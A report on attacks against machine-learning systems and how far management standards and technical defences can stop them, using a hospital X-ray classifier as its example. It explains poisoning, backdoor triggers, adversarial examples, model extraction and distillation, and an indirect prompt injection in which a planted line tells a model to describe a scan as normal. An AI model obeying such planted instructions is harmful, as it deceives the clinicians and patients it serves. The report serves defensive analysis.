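# Management controls and technical defences against attacks on machine-learning systems

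## How machine-learning systems are attacked and what a management system is

In machine learning, a computer produces a program by fitting it to examples, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. People use these programs to interpret medical scans, filter spam and answer questions in ordinary language. The programs have weaknesses that other software lacks, because anyone who can influence the examples or choose the inputs has some influence over what the program does. Researchers call the study of these weaknesses adversarial machine learning.

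Many organisations manage security through policies, named roles, risk assessments, records and audits. ISO/IEC 27001 describes how to do this for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 does so for artificial intelligence. Both are international standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets either one. How well certification protects a model against attacks depends on details of both the attacks and the standards.

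### Training, parameters and queries

A hospital that wants software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays might gather tens of thousands of old images and have radiologists label each one "pneumonia" or "clear". The model is a mathematical function containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm runs the images through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. In symbols, training searches for parameters θ that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where n is the number of images, f is the model, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and L is a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label.

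Developers train the program on images without writing rules for what pneumonia looks like. Whatever it learns is stored in its parameters, which a reviewer can't read the way she could read ordinary code.

Once training ends, the hospital deploys the model. A radiographer submits a new X-ray, and the computer runs it through the function with the parameters now fixed and returns a result such as "pneumonia, 93%". Running a trained model on new input is called inference, and a single request is a query. Users don't need access to the parameters to query the model, so another clinic could rent the classifier over the internet without seeing them.

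*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places attacks on this same timeline. An attacker at the training stage controls some of the data, labels, parameters or code, while one at the deployment stage changes inputs or studies outputs. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by which of six capabilities the attacker needs.

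### Attacks during training

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model produces wrong outputs. Someone with write access to the hospital's archive might relabel a few hundred pneumonia images as clear, or a research partner might contribute doctored scans. The attacker may want to make the classifier less accurate overall or make it fail on a few chosen cases. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies altered images but doesn't control how the hospital labels them. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

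A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to the corner of some training images and labels all of them "clear". The classifier may work normally on ordinary X-rays, and so pass the hospital's accuracy tests, yet output "clear" whenever the square is present. To use a backdoor planted this way, the attacker must be able to alter both the training data and the images the classifier later receives. A contractor who trains the model for the hospital could instead plant a backdoor by altering the training code, and a supplier could deliver a model with one already in its parameters, which the literature calls model poisoning.

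### Attacks during use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. In a hospital, it might be an X-ray with noise too faint for a radiologist to notice, which changes the model's output from "pneumonia" to "clear". A person making a fraudulent insurance claim would want the opposite change. Outside medicine, researchers have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The attacker has not changed the training data or the parameters, and may have only enough access to the hospital's network to submit an image.

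Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which take text as input and produce text in reply. The attacker places instructions in text the model reads, so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard of May 2026 on the cybersecurity of AI systems, distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves them in material that the system will process later. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that reads the referral letter and drafts a report for the doctor. An attacker could then insert a line in the letter telling the model to describe the scan as normal.

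The remaining attacks extract information and leave the model's behaviour alone.

Model inversion uses a model's outputs or parameters to reconstruct features of its training data. An attacker might recover something resembling a patient's scan, or a sensitive detail about the patient. Membership inference determines only whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. This can still reveal sensitive information. If every image in the training set came from patients of an HIV clinic, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. ("Inference" here means the attacker's deduction, not the running of a model.) Model extraction is copying all or part of a model by querying it and studying the answers. The copy has commercial value, and an attacker can also use it to test adversarial examples in private.

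A hospital can't rely on guarding its archive to prevent the first two, because the model it offers may still leak training data to people who interact with it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this can happen even when cryptographic methods keep the data secret throughout training.

Terminology varies between documents. CEN-CENELEC includes tampering with material that a system looks up while in use under data poisoning, and theft of the model file under model extraction. Below, data poisoning refers only to tampering with training data, and model extraction only to copying a model through queries. Stealing an administrator's password and downloading the parameters is an ordinary computer break-in. Both the American taxonomy and the European draft leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, the area ISO/IEC 27001 mainly covers.

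### The parts of a management system

ISO/IEC's directives for writing management-system standards (2021) define a management system as a set of interacting elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. In practice, it is how an organisation directs and checks its own work. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same definition, which appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical adoption, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The two standards also share their clause structure, so a hospital can run one system for both.

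The steps below follow the July 2022 final draft of ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management systems — Requirements* (2022).

**Scope.** The organisation decides and documents what the management system covers, taking into account where its activities depend on those of others. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The radiology department might therefore hold a certificate while the research group that trained the classifier does not, so anyone relying on the certificate should read its scope first.

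In a risk assessment, the hospital first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information, names an owner for each risk, estimates the consequences and the realistic likelihood, and ranks the risks. A poisoned image archive would be a loss of integrity, and a successful model inversion would be a loss of confidentiality. ISO/IEC ask that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results, but these still depend on the assessors' judgement, and a team that has never heard of membership inference is unlikely to list it as a risk.

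For each risk that needs treatment, the hospital decides which controls are necessary. It may design them itself or take them from any source, but it must then compare its choice with the catalogue of controls in Annex A of the standard to check that it has overlooked nothing. ISO/IEC describe the catalogue as not exhaustive, so the hospital may also choose a control that is not listed there, such as a training method that makes the classifier harder to fool. The reason for choosing it has to come from the hospital's own risk assessment.

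A **statement of applicability** lists the necessary controls, why the organisation chose them and whether they are in place, and gives a reason for leaving out any control in Annex A. The organisation may exclude Annex A controls, but it can't exclude any requirement in the main clauses and still claim conformity. A published example is Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2025). In its row on access rights, the control is that the company should provide, review, modify and remove access according to its policy, and the entries are "Yes", "Risk Assessment, contractual obligation" and "Control implemented". The row on supplier relationships is much the same. These rows show which controls the company has adopted and why, but not how often anyone reviews the access list. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 typically also keep such a statement, along with an AI policy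 and a risk treatment plan, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* that standard.

The risk owners must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the chosen measures are applied. ISO/IEC don't expect this risk to be zero.

**Internal audit, management review and corrective action.** These steps are meant to keep the management system in use after its documents are written. In an internal audit, people acting for the hospital check whether staff do what the documents prescribe. In a management review, senior managers look at the audit results, incidents and changed circumstances, and decide what to alter. Corrective action removes the cause of a fault. Suppose an auditor finds that three former employees can still write to the image archive. The hospital closes their accounts to fix the immediate fault. It then takes corrective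 action by finding out that the personnel office never tells the IT department who has left, and changing the leaving procedure so that it does.

This reduces the risk of data poisoning, because three fewer people can now alter the training images, but it does nothing to stop an outsider from submitting an X-ray with noise added.

### What a certificate attests

Certification bodies, which may be private or governmental, audit other organisations' management systems and issue certificates. *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (ISO/IEC, 2015) sets the rules for these bodies. Under these rules, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. An auditor who finds that everyone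 ignores a well-written access policy should therefore record a nonconformity, and a major one if the failure affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. ISO/IEC (2025) adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, which provide for surveillance audits after the first certificate, recertification, and suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

According to the rulebook, auditors look at samples, so an audit does not guarantee complete conformity. The client pays the certifier, which ISO/IEC acknowledge as a potential threat to impartiality. Under the rulebook, the client remains responsible for achieving the intended results.

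A different limit matters more for attacks on models, though, and it would remain even if every auditor were perfect. The ISO/IEC directives forbid management system standards from including specifications, test methods or performance levels for the products of the organisation that applies them. Such a standard therefore can't require a classifier to withstand a given attack at a given success rate, and an auditor has no performance threshold to check the model against. The auditor can establish that the hospital has and follows a process for assessing risks to its classifier, but someone has to attack the classifier to find out whether it resists a particular attack.

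The hospital could partly get round this by using the security objectives that ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to set, and to make measurable if practicable. One objective could be that its classifier stay above some accuracy under a named attack. An auditor should then expect to see test results and some response to bad ones. But the hospital would have picked the attack, the test and the threshold, and a customer looking only at the certificate would know none of them. In the European draft, by contrast, CEN-CENELEC put poisoning and adversarial testing in a clause of requirements and the AI management system in an annex of recommendations. The draft is still out for comment, with publication forecast for January 2027.

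### "Control" is a wider word than "management control"

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management standard, but the controls in its Annex A include technical measures as well as management ones. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, mainly through mergers, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. They fall into four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. The security-software vendors Drata and NordLayer give the same sizes for the last three groups, and adding Drata's figure for the organisational group brings the total to 93.

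| Group | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Policies, access rights, supplier relationships |
| People | 8 | Screening, awareness training, remote work |
| Physical | 14 | Secure areas, equipment, disposal of storage media |
| Technological | 34 | Cryptography, malware protection, backups, logging, secure development |

More than a third of the controls in the catalogue are technological, including seven of the eleven that were new in 2022. A certified organisation therefore has more than paperwork to defend itself against an attacker.

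Annex A's four groups don't match the distinction that matters for machine learning, which is between management controls and technical defences. In this report, a management control acts on people, permissions, suppliers, records or decisions, while a technical defence is built into the data pipeline, the training algorithm, the model or the software around it. Some of Annex A's technological controls are technical defences, such as logging the queries to a classifier. Others mainly enforce a decision about permissions, as when software blocks a login that a manager has not approved. Encryption, malware scanning and backups are valuable, but they don't change a classifier's output on a doctored X-ray. An organisation can therefore tick off every technological control in the catalogue without changing how its model responds to an attack.

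Changing the model does not guarantee protection either. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work, and those defences can fail when somebody finds a better attack.

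For each attack, the hospital therefore has to work out what the attacker must be able to do, and whether it can remove that ability by deciding who has access to what, whom it buys from and what it records. If it can't, engineers have to change the model or the software around it. If that isn't enough either, a named person has to accept the remaining risk or switch the classifier off.

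## How to tell whether a management control can stop an attack

The table lists the six attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues name, along with the attacks that use them. The last column applies the list to the hospital's X-ray classifier.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks that use it | Can the hospital withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training images | Data poisoning, backdoors | Yes for its own archive, hardly for data from the open web |
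| Label limit | Supply images, but not set their labels | Clean-label poisoning | It can impose this limit by labelling every image itself |
| Model control | Change the parameters | Model poisoning | Yes if it trains the model and guards the file; otherwise it relies on the supplier |
| Source code control | Change the training code or a library it uses | Backdoors | Partly, because outsiders write many of the libraries |
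| Testing data control | Change the images the deployed model receives | Adversarial examples, backdoor triggers | Only if no outsider supplies images |
| Query access | Submit images and see the results | Black-box adversarial examples, membership inference, model inversion, model extraction | Only if no outsider uses the service |

"Label limit" is an odd entry because it marks something the attacker can't do. A dishonest research partner who can't set the labels can still plant a backdoor by doctoring only the images, though this typically takes more doctored images.

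Some attacks can take several routes. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, the source code or the parameters. If a hospital locks its data archive but hands the training to a contractor it has never vetted, the routes through the code and the parameters stay open. The hospital can block the attack only if, for every route, it can withhold at least one capability that the route needs. In symbols, if R₁, …, Rₖ are the sets of capabilities that the routes need and C is the set that the hospital can withhold, C must share at least one member with every Rᵢ.

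Every route to a backdoor attack requires testing data control, because the trigger has to appear in an image. Denying attackers that control would be enough to stop the attack, but this is difficult because the trigger can be a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors in face-recognition systems that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, and a patient could carry a small metal shape into the X-ray room without touching a computer.

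Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker may know only what the model returns. Keeping the design secret makes white-box attacks, the stronger kind, harder. But black-box attacks also succeed against classifiers, so secrecy helps the hospital less than removing one of the attacker's capabilities would.

### The argument

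1. Every attack needs certain capabilities, and an attacker who lacks one of them can't carry it out.
2. A management control acts on people, permissions, suppliers, records or decisions. It doesn't change how the model responds to a given input.
3. By itself, then, a management control can stop an attack in only two ways: by removing a capability the attack needs, or by keeping a successful attack from doing much harm.
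4. In either case the organisation has to be able to bear the cost.
5. A service open to outsiders gives them query access, and the organisation can't remove that without closing the service to them.

If an attack needs only queries to an open service, no decision about permissions will stop it. Managers can limit the harm or ask engineers to change the system.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but its usefulness depends on the list of capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues listed these six capabilities for predictive models such as classifiers, and they treat language models separately. The nearest match for prompt injection is testing data control, since the text a language model reads is its input. Someone may also find a new attack that requires less capability than the known ones.

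Removing a capability, as premise 3 requires, is a matter of degree. After the hospital closed the accounts of three former employees, current staff could still write to the archive. A capability counts as removed when few enough people still have it, and the organisation watches them closely enough, for the risk owner to accept the remaining risk.

Management controls that limit the harm from a successful attack are easy to overlook. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan that the classifier marks "clear". A doctored X-ray still fools the classifier, but the added noise is too faint to mislead a person, so the radiologist sees the pneumonia before the patient goes home. This control works, but it uses up much of the time that the hospital bought the classifier to save, which is why the argument needs premise 4.

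Because of Premise 5, whether a management control can stop an attack depends on the deployment. If only the hospital's radiographers can reach the classifier, the hospital decides who may query it. If the hospital rents the same classifier to other clinics over the internet, it has much less control over who queries it, although the parameters and their weaknesses are identical. Whether management can stop membership inference, for example, can therefore be answered only for a particular model offered to particular people.

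### Three possible results

For a given attack on a given deployment, the test can come out in three ways.

Management controls are enough to stop an attack when the attacker needs something that the hospital can reasonably withhold. For example, an outsider who wants to relabel images in a closed archive needs write access, and the hospital can restrict that to four people and record every change they make.

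**Management must order a technical defence that works.** In this case the hospital can't withhold the capability an attacker needs, but engineers know how to make it much less useful to the attacker. An outside clinic that rents the classifier can try membership inference on it. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one patient's record can change the trained model. This limits what the clinic can learn, but usually makes the classifier less accurate. Engineers have to build differential privacy into the training, and managers have to decide that the hospital needs it, pay for it and accept any loss of accuracy.

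**No technical defence suffices.** The clinic can also submit doctored X-rays. According to Vassilev and colleagues, designing models that resist such images and stay accurate is an open problem. Managers must then restrict how the classifier is used, for instance by requiring a radiologist to read each scan, or accept the remaining risk.

The boundary between the last two results depends on what counts as a working defence. Many defences have failed against better attacks, so a sensible rule is to count a defence as working only after someone has tried an adaptive attack on it, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Neither a supplier's statement that its model is "robust" nor a line in a statement of applicability meets that standard.

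### Objections

One could object that management and technical measures are not really distinct, because organisations choose technical defences through their management systems. On this view, a technical defence that a hospital chooses under ISO/IEC 27001 is a product of its management system.

Managers can order that a system be defended, but the order has no effect on an attacker until engineers carry it out, and the result then depends on whether they have a good defence to install. Suppose two hospitals have the same policies and the same minutes recording a decision to protect the classifier, but one installs a defence that holds and the other installs one that a graduate student breaks in a week. If both had also ordered regular attacks on their own classifiers, the second hospital would have discovered the weakness sooner. That is a benefit of good management, but the hospital would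 still need a better defence. A management system makes the most difference when a working defence exists and nobody has installed it.

An organisation can also decline to deploy a model at all. The hospital's directors could stop every attack in the table by deciding not to use the classifier, because attackers would then have no model to query or to fool with doctored images. If the test ignored what the organisation gives up by such a decision, management controls would always suffice, and the test could not separate the attacks they can stop from those that need a technical defence.

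But whether to switch the classifier off depends on the money at stake. If it saves €400,000 of radiologists' time a year and the hospital expects doctored scans to cost it €50,000, the hospital should keep it on. If the expected loss were €600,000, the hospital should switch it off. Most real choices lie between these extremes, such as keeping the classifier for internal use or excluding certain kinds of patient. Withdrawal can also come too late, because the hospital can't take back a copy of the parameters, or enough answers to train a substitute, once an outsider has them.

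A harder objection to answer is that technical defences decay without upkeep, so in the long run they depend on management anyway. Recent experience supports this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards. In one case, operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese developer Z.ai first tried to copy the cyberattack abilities of a model called Claude Fable. When Anthropic strengthened its protections, they turned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary of the findings by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for this kind of copying, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards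 Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

Technical defences need management too. A test shows only that a defence worked on the day it was tested, so the result needs a date, an owner and a budget for repeating the test. A hospital that buys a defence and then forgets about it may end up no safer than one that never bought it. Management controls decay in much the same way, as the three forgotten accounts showed. But upkeep alone is not enough when an attacker finds a way round a technical defence. A diligent owner will notice and ask for a fix, but engineers still have to find one.

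### Dataset hashes and query limits

Some measures, such as checking a file's hash, are hard to classify as either management controls or technical defences. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Suppose the hospital's data manager computes the hash of the image archive on the day the radiologists finish checking it. Four months later, before training starts, an engineer computes it again. If somebody has relabelled 300 images in the meantime, the strings won't match.

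Calculating the hash is technical, but the software for it is free and reliable. When the check fails, it may be because nobody recorded the first hash, or because the data manager stored it next to the archive, where the person who altered the images could replace it too. Or the engineer may see the mismatch and train the model anyway because the project is late. The software works in all of these cases, so the hospital needs a rule, a safe place for the record and someone with the authority to stop the training. Under the test, management controls therefore suffice here.

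Hashes are sufficient only against changes made after they were recorded. A matching hash does not show that the images were sound to begin with. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest this kind of protection for datasets that developers have already cleaned. For data gathered from the web, there may never have been a clean copy to hash.

A query limit has to be low enough to hinder an attacker but high enough for legitimate users to do their work. A manager can limit each account to 100 X-rays a day, and software can enforce this without error. But according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce an adversarial example. An attacker who needs all 1,000 would finish in ten days with one account, or in one day with ten accounts. A limit of five a day would lengthen an attack from one account to 200 days, but a busy radiographer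 would reach that limit in a morning.

Some attackers can avoid the limit. They train a substitute model, use it to craft an adversarial image, and submit only that image to the hospital. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Attackers can train the substitute by querying the target, but researchers have also trained substitutes without querying it.

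The hospital could instead have the classifier return only "pneumonia", without the "93%". Attack methods that rely on confidence scores would then no longer work, but Vassilev and colleagues list several that need only the label. A query limit still slows an attacker down and gives the hospital time to notice, if somebody looks at the logs.

### Two ways to steal a model

Organisations often list theft of the parameter file and model extraction as one risk, "model theft", but the test gives a different result for each.

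To copy the model file, an attacker must have permission to read it or get round that restriction. The hospital can keep the file on one server, name the three engineers who may open it, log every download and put the same duties into its contract with the cloud provider. One of the engineers could still sell a copy, but ISO/IEC 27001 already addresses this kind of risk. Protecting the file also keeps a thief from getting the parameters needed for white-box attacks.

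None of these controls affects a customer who builds a copy of a model from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using only the access that any customer had. In its last step, such a model multiplies a list of d numbers by a matrix W to score every word or piece of a word that might come next. There are usually far more scores than d, but the lists of scores all lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however many prompts the customer sends. With enough of these lists, the customer can find d by counting the independent directions, and can then work out W, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the outputs.

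Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that d was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found d for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000. A query limit has to be very low to stop an attack that costs under $20.

An attacker who steals one layer of a model doesn't have a working copy. In late 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described earlier research as stealing isolated components of large language models. But someone can obtain a model's abilities without its parameters by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it to another company's model without permission is a form of model extraction.

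In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They say GPT-5 was among the models that DeepSeek copied to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first version of R1, so only later versions could have drawn on it.

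The developers published these counts themselves. Anthropic's first, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), covered three Chinese companies. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba (The Next Web, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*), and in September it gave a much higher figure for the same company (Süddeutsche Zeitung, *KI-Firma Anthropic*). It also counted the requests that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, relayed to Claude over ten days (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). OpenAI's count covers two days in July (The Tribune, *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*). The last column is the number of requests divided by the number of accounts.

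| Reported in | Developer's attribution | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| The Next Web, on the June letter | Alibaba | nearly 25,000 | nearly 29 million | about 1,160 |
| Süddeutsche Zeitung, September 2026 | Alibaba | over 3,500 | over 151 million in May to July | about 43,000 |
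| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in ten days | about 56 |
| The Tribune, October 2026 | Partly people associated with Moonshot | over 4,000 | 16,000 in two days | about 4 |

The last column shows that a limit on each account can do little. It might catch an account that sends 43,000 requests in three months, about 470 a day, but no commercial service could set it low enough to catch accounts that send four requests in two days. A stricter limit mainly pushes copiers to open more accounts, which they seem able to do. Anthropic found one network of intermediaries running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and saw new accounts replace the ones it banned. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe operators who spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one route closes.

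Checking who opens an account is a management control that helps more, because it makes each new account more expensive. But it doesn't stop someone from buying records of conversations with a model, since the buyer doesn't need an account with the model's developer. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data suppliers.

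All these counts come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking part of the July campaign to Moonshot. OpenAI also gave no success rate for the attempts. Who sent the requests hardly matters for the test, which depends on how they got in. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators worked through interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

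The July campaign targeted the intermediate steps that OpenAI's models use to work through a problem. OpenAI hides these steps from customers, and they are valuable training material. The company banned or restricted accounts and changed the software to make hidden reasoning harder to extract. In November 2026 it published results from its own adaptive tests in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable reports that the success rate for attacks on reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

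If these figures hold up outside the company, hidden reasoning is a case where managers can order a technical defence that works. Even then, at a success rate of 0.2%, about 32 of 16,000 attempts as strong as those in the test would still succeed, compared with more than 8,600 before.

Developers can hide a model's reasoning but not its answers, because customers pay to see them. OpenAI found that models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it, so hiding the reasoning makes a copy worse but doesn't prevent one. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter the responses they give to suspected copiers. This could spoil the copy, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and might never learn why.

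Google's John Hultquist warns in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* that smaller companies running their own models also risk having them cloned, particularly if they trained them on sensitive business data. A hospital is a less tempting target than OpenAI, but a clinic that rents the hospital's X-ray classifier could send it 20,000 of the clinic's own unlabelled scans over a year, keep the answers and train a classifier on them. The clinic's traffic might look like any busy customer's. The hospital can forbid this in the contract and sue if it finds out, or it can keep the classifier in-house and give up the rental income. If it rents the classifier out, the risk owner should assume that a determined customer can make a rough copy, and set the price accordingly.

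## What the standards require against attacks on AI systems

A document on AI security can require the hospital to follow a process, such as assessing the risk that somebody will submit a doctored X-ray. It can also require a named measure, such as training the classifier on doctored X-rays so that it learns to withstand them, or a tested result, such as 85% accuracy on X-rays altered by a stated method.

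A hospital can complete the process a standard requires, or carry out a measure it names badly, and still have a classifier that fails on every doctored scan. Only a test result depends on how the classifier behaves, and it covers only the attacks in the test.

The table applies this to the two management standards and three other documents: ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on attacks; the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and prEN 18282, the European draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

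| Document | Status at the end of 2026 | Process | Named measures against attacks on models | Tested result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certifiable standard | Required | Mostly general security controls | No threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Required | Left largely to the organisation | No threshold |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Suggested | Suggested for each threat | Not required |
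| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | Suggested | Left largely to the organisation | No threshold |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Required | Required, but a provider may justify alternatives | Required, with acceptance criteria |

### What the management standards leave to the organisation

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Annex B gives advice on implementing them, and Annex C lists sources of AI risk, such as models whose behaviour drifts after deployment or whose outputs nobody can explain. Besides the ordinary risk assessment, an organisation must assess a system's effects on individuals, groups or society where these could be serious. The hospital would have to ask what happens to a patient whose pneumonia the X-ray classifier misses. The answer is much the same whether the cause is a faulty scanner or an attacker,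 so this assessment can show how much harm an attack would do but not how it would work.

According to *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, section B.7.2 of the standard briefly mentions security risks to data during development. This may prompt the hospital to add poisoning to its list of risks, but a data manager is unlikely to learn from it how to find the poisoned images.

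ISO/IEC 27001 has a related gap. OWASP points out that the standard doesn't explicitly cover the development environment, although an organisation can address this through its management system if it lists the right assets and threats. OWASP recommends adding training and test data, model parameters and technical documentation to the list. Suppose the hospital's list contains the patient database and the web server but omits the folder of training images. Then nobody assesses the risk to that folder, and an auditor who works from the list may never ask about it.

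Some controls also assume that developers don't need real data, which is often untrue in machine learning. ISO/IEC 27002, the companion guide to the controls in ISO/IEC 27001, includes a control that separates development, testing and live systems. Programmers of ordinary medical software can test it on invented patient records, so the real data stays protected in the live system. But a model that reads medical scans has to learn from real ones, so its developers handle sensitive data. OWASP therefore judges that the control only partly meets the need. It suggests dividing the development environment further, so that a programmer who builds the user interface can't alter the training images.

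For other tasks the general controls are enough. OWASP finds that ISO/IEC 27002 fully covers monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. To protect its archive, the hospital mostly needs to realise that its existing controls should apply there too.

### A page of guidance for each threat

ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026 after four years of work, should help teams learn about threats they need to assess. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary on the standard, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect.

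This fits well with ISO/IEC 27001, which lets an organisation take controls from any source. The hospital's staff could record whether each of the dozen threats applies to the X-ray classifier. An auditor who knew the list could ask why a risk assessment left out membership inference. But ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so the hospital can ignore any of it without breaching a requirement. And a single page on membership inference can't give much detail on which defence works for a hospital's classifier, a bank's fraud detector and a chatbot.

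One clause covers how mitigations interact. A measure against one attack can make another easier, which a team that works through the threats one at a time could miss. An example is federated learning, the subject of an annex to the standard, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their scans. OWASP notes that it lowers the risk that all the data leaks at once but raises the risk that some of it does. It also gives an attacker more places from which to poison the model, since any participating hospital might be dishonest or have an intruder on its network.

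IsecT criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders. The neglect of insiders is serious for data poisoning, because everyone with write access to a closed archive is an insider. The hospital would have to deal with them through the ordinary access controls of ISO/IEC 27001.

### NIST's framework and its unfinished companions

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), and "secure and resilient" is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Dhiman describes the framework as outcome-based rather than prescriptive, meaning that it states what an organisation should achieve but leaves the organisation to choose the means and the level of performance. The hospital might test its classifier, find that nine in ten doctored scans fool it, and still follow the framework, provided that it then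 managed the risk by having a radiologist read every scan.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile to the framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile identifies twelve areas of risk and proposes more than 200 actions. Colorado's original AI law recognised the framework, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as the basis for a defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

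NIST is also working on two documents that deal more directly with security. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. Only one of the profile's three focus areas is the security of AI systems themselves. The other two are the use of AI in cyber defence and protection against attackers who use AI. NIST took comments on this preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. It gathered further advice for the next draft at a workshop that month, and its cybersecurity centre held online sessions in the spring, according to NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*.

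The second project, a set of control overlays, comes closer to naming measures. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. NIST proposes five use cases, and the one on using and fine-tuning predictive AI would suit the X-ray classifier. The newest document on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, is still an annotated outline from January 2026, in which NIST asks readers which further controls to include. The project got its name in October, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter the documents it had already issued.

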